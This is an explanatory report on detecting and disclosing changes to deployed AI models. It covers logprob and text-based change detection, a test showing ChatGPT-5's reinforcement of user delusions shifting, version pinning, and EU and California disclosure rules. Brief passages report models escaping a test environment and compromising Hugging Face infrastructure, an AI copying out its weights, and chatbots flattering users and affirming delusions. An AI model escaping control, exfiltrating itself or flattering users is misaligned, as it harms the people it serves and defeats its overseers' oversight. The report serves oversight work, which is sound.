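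A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model may have a duty to preserve the system, even though the supplier controls the weights and can replace them. Its contract would also have to require the supplier to preserve them.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The draft guidance does not describe a matching ban on altering the model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

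Since the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office now supervises systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model and receives the Article 73 reports of serious incidents involving them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The EU AI Act has generally applied since August 2, 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

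### Objections to preserving the evidence

A company can protect users while it investigates a fault by withdrawing the faulty version from the public and studying an archived copy. A fault in the serving software is harder to archive because it may depend on live traffic and particular machines. In that case, the company can keep the faulty setup on one server, disconnect that server from users, and send it stored requests. If even that would delay correcting a dangerous fault, the company should correct it first and accept a poorer record.

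Privacy is a harder problem, because conversations may contain medical details, business secrets or other people's names. The company can keep its own test outputs in full, since they contain no user data. For real conversations, it can keep reports that users chose to submit, remove identifying details, limit who may read them, and set a date for deletion. Some evidence will still be lost. For instance, a fault that appears only with certain names may vanish when the company removes those names. Investigators can try to recreate the fault with invented names before the company deletes the originals.

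Storing a model is cheap compared with keeping it in service. Anthropic describes its commitment to preserving weights as low-cost, whereas the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Maintaining software and hardware that can still run the old model costs more. A company could reasonably keep a withdrawn version ready to run until it has confirmed the cause of the problem, then move it to cheaper storage.

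Stored weights can also be stolen. Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that it could be reckless to keep the weights of a model dangerous enough to require an emergency shutdown, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out. He concludes that in that situation Anthropic should break its promise to preserve weights, and perhaps should not have made it. One reply proposes isolated offline storage, similar to how laboratories keep smallpox.

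For a model that merely flatters people, theft is no worse a risk than for the version in use, and offline storage is ample protection. Haggstrom's argument is stronger for a model that could help someone build a weapon or that has tried to escape, because even offline storage depends on people following the rules for decades. The company might have to destroy such a model's weights, but it should first notify the authorities, let an independent investigator examine the weights under guard, and preserve the test results and the reasons for the decision.

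## Checking updates from outside the developer

Customers, researchers and regulators who lack the developer's records can still query a model and study what the provider publishes. They can often tell that something changed, and sometimes what changed, but rarely whether anyone intended it.

### Detecting a change from token probabilities

Some providers return the logarithms of a model's highest token probabilities, called logprobs, along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to detect changes by sending a model the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. The prompt can be meaningless because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the next-token probabilities after any input.

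Logprobs also vary when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in changing batches and on different chips. The method therefore compares groups of readings, such as ten from before a suspected change and ten from after it. It averages each token's logprob within each group and computes

S = average over all tokens of |mean logprob before − mean logprob after|

To see how large S gets by chance, a computer pools the 20 readings, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If the real S is larger than nearly all of these recalculated values, the model or its serving software has probably changed.

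Chauvin and colleagues also built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change such methods can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, while others had weights removed or random noise added. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a technique that uses fewer computing resources by training a small add-on. In one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

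The table compares the methods on the whole benchmark. AUC measures how well each test separates changed models from unchanged ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logprob tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of sampled answers | 0.67 | $146 |

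The advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is enormous.

The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) A provider can also make the checks more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

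### Detecting a change from text alone

When a provider hides the probabilities, an outsider can compare samples of text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects answers to the same prompts from two sources and tests whether they could come from the same distribution. The test measures how many characters or tokens differ between pairs of answers. If answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source, the models are probably different.

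*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, for auditors who have a copy of the weights. For each prompt, the auditor generates about 100 answers locally and ranks the provider's answer among them by probability. If the provider serves the same model, its answers should be spread evenly over the ranks. This can reveal whether a hosting company has altered an open model, but nobody outside the developer can use it on a closed one.

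Comparing whole answers takes many tokens because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use far fewer by looking for prompts whose two most probable first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, where a model chooses its most probable token, most prompts always produce the same first token. When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences determine which one the model chooses, so the first token varies. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always chooses the same token.

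They find these prompts by sending short random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each as a reference, and later request three new answers to each of five prompts. One prompt isn't enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all match by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). With five prompts, the answers to every prompt would all match only about once in 1,000 checks.

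On an expanded version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 to reach 0.88. The new method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, and it found usable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It doesn't work when a provider hides a model's reasoning, because the first token is then not visible.

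### What an alarm means

Logprob tracking flagged 37 changes on 189 live endpoints over more than four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers had written to four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The text-only method flagged 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. The changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of these 8. It shows that the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model.

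Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the other alarms were real or mattered to users. Both methods respond to any systematic difference, so new training, new chips or a more compact way of storing the weights could each trigger an alarm. A slight shift in the probabilities after "x" may have no noticeable effect on a conversation.

The lack of an alarm also proves little. A provider could shorten its model's answers by making the token that ends them more likely, without affecting the first token. It could also recognize the monitoring requests and answer them with the old model, though it would risk a scandal.

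These tests are most useful as a cheap way to decide when to run better ones. A customer could run one of the cheap tests every hour and, if it flags a change, follow up with its own regression suite or a diffing method that needs only query access to the model.

### ChatGPT-5, tested twice under one name

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, show how much a model can change while its name stays the same. They studied whether chatbots encourage delusions, using 14 opening messages from the SpiralBench benchmark. In one, a user who has slept two hours says that elevators keep stopping at the right floor and takes this as a sign. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the trusting user for 20 turns. A fixed version of GPT-5 graded each of the chatbot's replies for four positive behaviors, such as pushing back and referring the user to help, and four negative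 ones, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true. Each instance counted for 1 to 3 points.

SpiralBench's creator, a coauthor of the paper, tested ChatGPT-5 in mid-August 2025, soon after its launch. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October using the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. The model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, but by October the ratio had reversed, with a difference of about the same order of magnitude. Human graders scored only the October conversations and found a less extreme balance, with 5.05 positive points per turn to 1.95 negative.

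The comparison has weaknesses. Different people ran the two tests, each test used only 14 conversations, and nobody ran the August model twice to measure the noise. Kaplan notes that none of the outside drift studies he reviewed, including this one, gives the smallest change it could have detected. But GPT-4o's results through the same kind of access were about the same on both dates, so a change in the testing setup is an unlikely explanation. The reversal also looks much too large to be noise, although the exact ratios are uncertain.

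According to OpenAI, this name is an alias for the version ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI never promised that the model behind it would stay the same. The change may well have been deliberate, since it was an improvement and OpenAI was then under pressure over chatbots that fed users' delusions, but the transcripts aren't enough to confirm this.

Testing through the API also doesn't show exactly what ChatGPT's users experience. GPT-4o scored 12.70 negative points per turn through the API and 7.40 on the ChatGPT website. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. An overseer concerned about the public therefore has to test the public product. This is slow, and for this comparison research assistants had to copy every message by hand.

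### What pinning a version protects

A customer can avoid changes like this one by pinning a version, which means calling a dated snapshot instead of an alias. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offer model names with a date or version number, but only five document that a customer can pin one, and only two list the snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in 19 months.

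Pinning a model version doesn't guarantee that its behavior stays the same. Facchini had the dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 act as a startup investor in September 2025 and again a year later, using identical prompts. The nine biases he measured, taken as a group, differed significantly between the two tests (p = 0.005). For example, the model offered founders with French names more money than those with White American names in the first test but not in the second. No single bias passed the strictest statistical test, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern but not in any particular bias. A third test five weeks later found no detectable difference from the second.

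Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the serving software or replaced the model. Logprob tracking had detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but it covered only part of 2025, so the two results don't conflict.

A pinned version also has an end date. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down this snapshot three months later, although its policy is to give six months' notice. Mistral also gave three months' notice instead of six for one of its models. Another host may keep a version longer. Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own interface. But hosts may use different filters or numerical precision, so the copy may behave differently.

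Pinning gives a customer time to compare the old version with the new one, as long as the customer starts testing before the old version's shutdown date.

### What release notes and system cards contain

Eight of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's comparison publish a changelog, but these changelogs are much more likely to cover new models and prices than changes to existing models. Only three or four providers describe how an existing version's behavior changed (the paper's text and scores disagree on the number), and two flag changes relevant to safety. Chishti and colleagues note that release notes describe general improvements, whereas a customer may need to know about output formats or error handling.

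Developers publish more in system cards and model cards, their reports on a model's tests. Seven providers publish numerical safety results, and six, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compare successive versions. The table shows how those three differ, based on Facchini's review of their policies and Abraham and Bucknall's comparison.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | 6 months | 60 days | None for stable versions |
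| What can change under a fixed name | The serving setup, a few times a year | Infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings | The model itself: requests for gemini-3.7-flash have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since October 8, 2026 |
| Model named in the safety report | GPT-5's card uses general labels, not a dated snapshot | Opus 4.7's card names the final released snapshot, though some figures come from other versions | Gemini 3 Pro's card uses the product name |
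| Disclosure score, out of 37 | 23 | 20 | 18 |

No provider gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in the safety report. Anthropic comes closest to linking its tests to the model it serves, and it also disclosed a change outside the weights when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 with a new safety filter. Part of this verification is feasible, because the hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a checksum, which an evaluator can record and compare later.

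None of the 29 questions in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard covers whether a provider stated its intended changes before release. An overseer can learn from a card that refusals fell, but the company may have chosen which differences to highlight after seeing them.

Contracts can also discourage outsiders from checking updates. Six of the nine providers prohibit benchmarking or have broad rules against competing uses that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors and researchers.

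### Which updates trigger disclosure

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report is due by the time of release (Mayer Brown, 2025). It summarizes the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, with trade secrets removed if necessary, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

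The law sets no threshold for "substantially modified" and leaves much of the decision to developers. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Under the law, these developers must explain in the framework how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

The phrase doesn't require a gain in capability, so extensive retraining that changed only a model's behavior could count. But the risk assessments concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore publish a complete report on an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 without mentioning flattery. A growing tendency to evade the developer's control would be relevant, because the law includes such evasion among the ways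 a catastrophe could happen.

According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, a separate California rule requires new documentation of training data after a "substantial modification" of a generative AI system. Outsiders can use this documentation to see what went into an update, but they would still have to work out its effects.

The EU's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models set an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model, regardless of how the modification changes its behavior. Training GPT-4o on the 6,000 coding tasks that made it broadly misaligned would have used a tiny fraction of that amount. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold doesn't address most changes to prompts, filters and other software around the model.

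The EU's voluntary code of practice covers more. It treats a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, as possible sources of systemic risk, and it expects signatories to update their risk reports when a change materially undermines the conclusions. A behavioral shift without a capability gain can therefore call for an updated report, but only if it affects one of these risks. Abraham and Bucknall object that "material" has no clear behavioral definition here either.

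Developers' safety frameworks have relied mainly on capability to decide which updates need assessment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered incremental updates if they brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition could catch a purely behavioral change, but only by coincidence. Developers revise these frameworks, and SB 53 requires an update at least once a year, so an overseer should check the current edition. A company can also be stricter in practice than its framework, as OpenAI was when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior.

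Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing "material change" with three triggers:

- A large shift in capability or in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- Any change to a component such as the system prompt, safety filter or routing would require a logged disclosure within a set period.

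Under this scheme, version 5 of the example chat model would probably need a full re-evaluation, because it answers 7% of harmful requests instead of 3%. The GPT-4o update would at least have required new documentation. Abraham and Bucknall give no firm thresholds and acknowledge that developers could tune their models to the chosen tests while other behavior drifts. The public would also learn from these triggers that a model had changed, but not which changes the developer had approved beforehand.

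### Publishing the intended changes before release

To classify a change as sanctioned or drift, an outsider needs to know what the developer intended before it saw the results. If OpenAI had declared in September 2025 that its next update would halve ChatGPT-5's reinforcement of delusions and leave its other behavior alone, Kirgis and colleagues could have compared the drop with the declared amount and treated any unexplained change in other behaviors as drift. Without such a declaration, they could report only that the model had improved.

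The developer could publish its declaration or, if it wants to keep its plans secret, deposit it with a third party such as a regulator or an auditor. The third party would record the date, compare the declaration with the results after release, and publish at least which changes stayed within their limits. Publishing only a checksum of the declaration would take even less work, but outsiders couldn't classify any changes until the developer revealed the text.

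Requiring developers to disclose intended changes would add little work if they already wrote such declarations for their own release boards. Developers would find it harder to present a side effect as an intended change, and users who found a new model strange would know which changes to expect. Over many updates, regulators could also see which developers control their training well. Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes.

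The objections are substantial. A public declaration can help competitors, and a precise account of which refusals a company is loosening can help people who want to misuse the model. Depositing the declaration with a third party avoids most of this, but the public then has to trust that party, much as patients have to trust the FDA to review change plans they can't see in full. Developers facing legal liability might also declare limits so wide that almost any result would fall within them. And developers change their systems so often that a rule covering every adjustment could delay urgent repairs or overwhelm the third party with paperwork.

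These objections are stronger against a rule that covers every change than against one limited to new model versions and planned changes to default behavior. Developers could release emergency fixes immediately, then file a declaration within days and mark it as late. Vague declarations are harder to prevent. The third party would need the authority to reject a declaration so vague that any update would satisfy it, and enough technical staff to recognize one.
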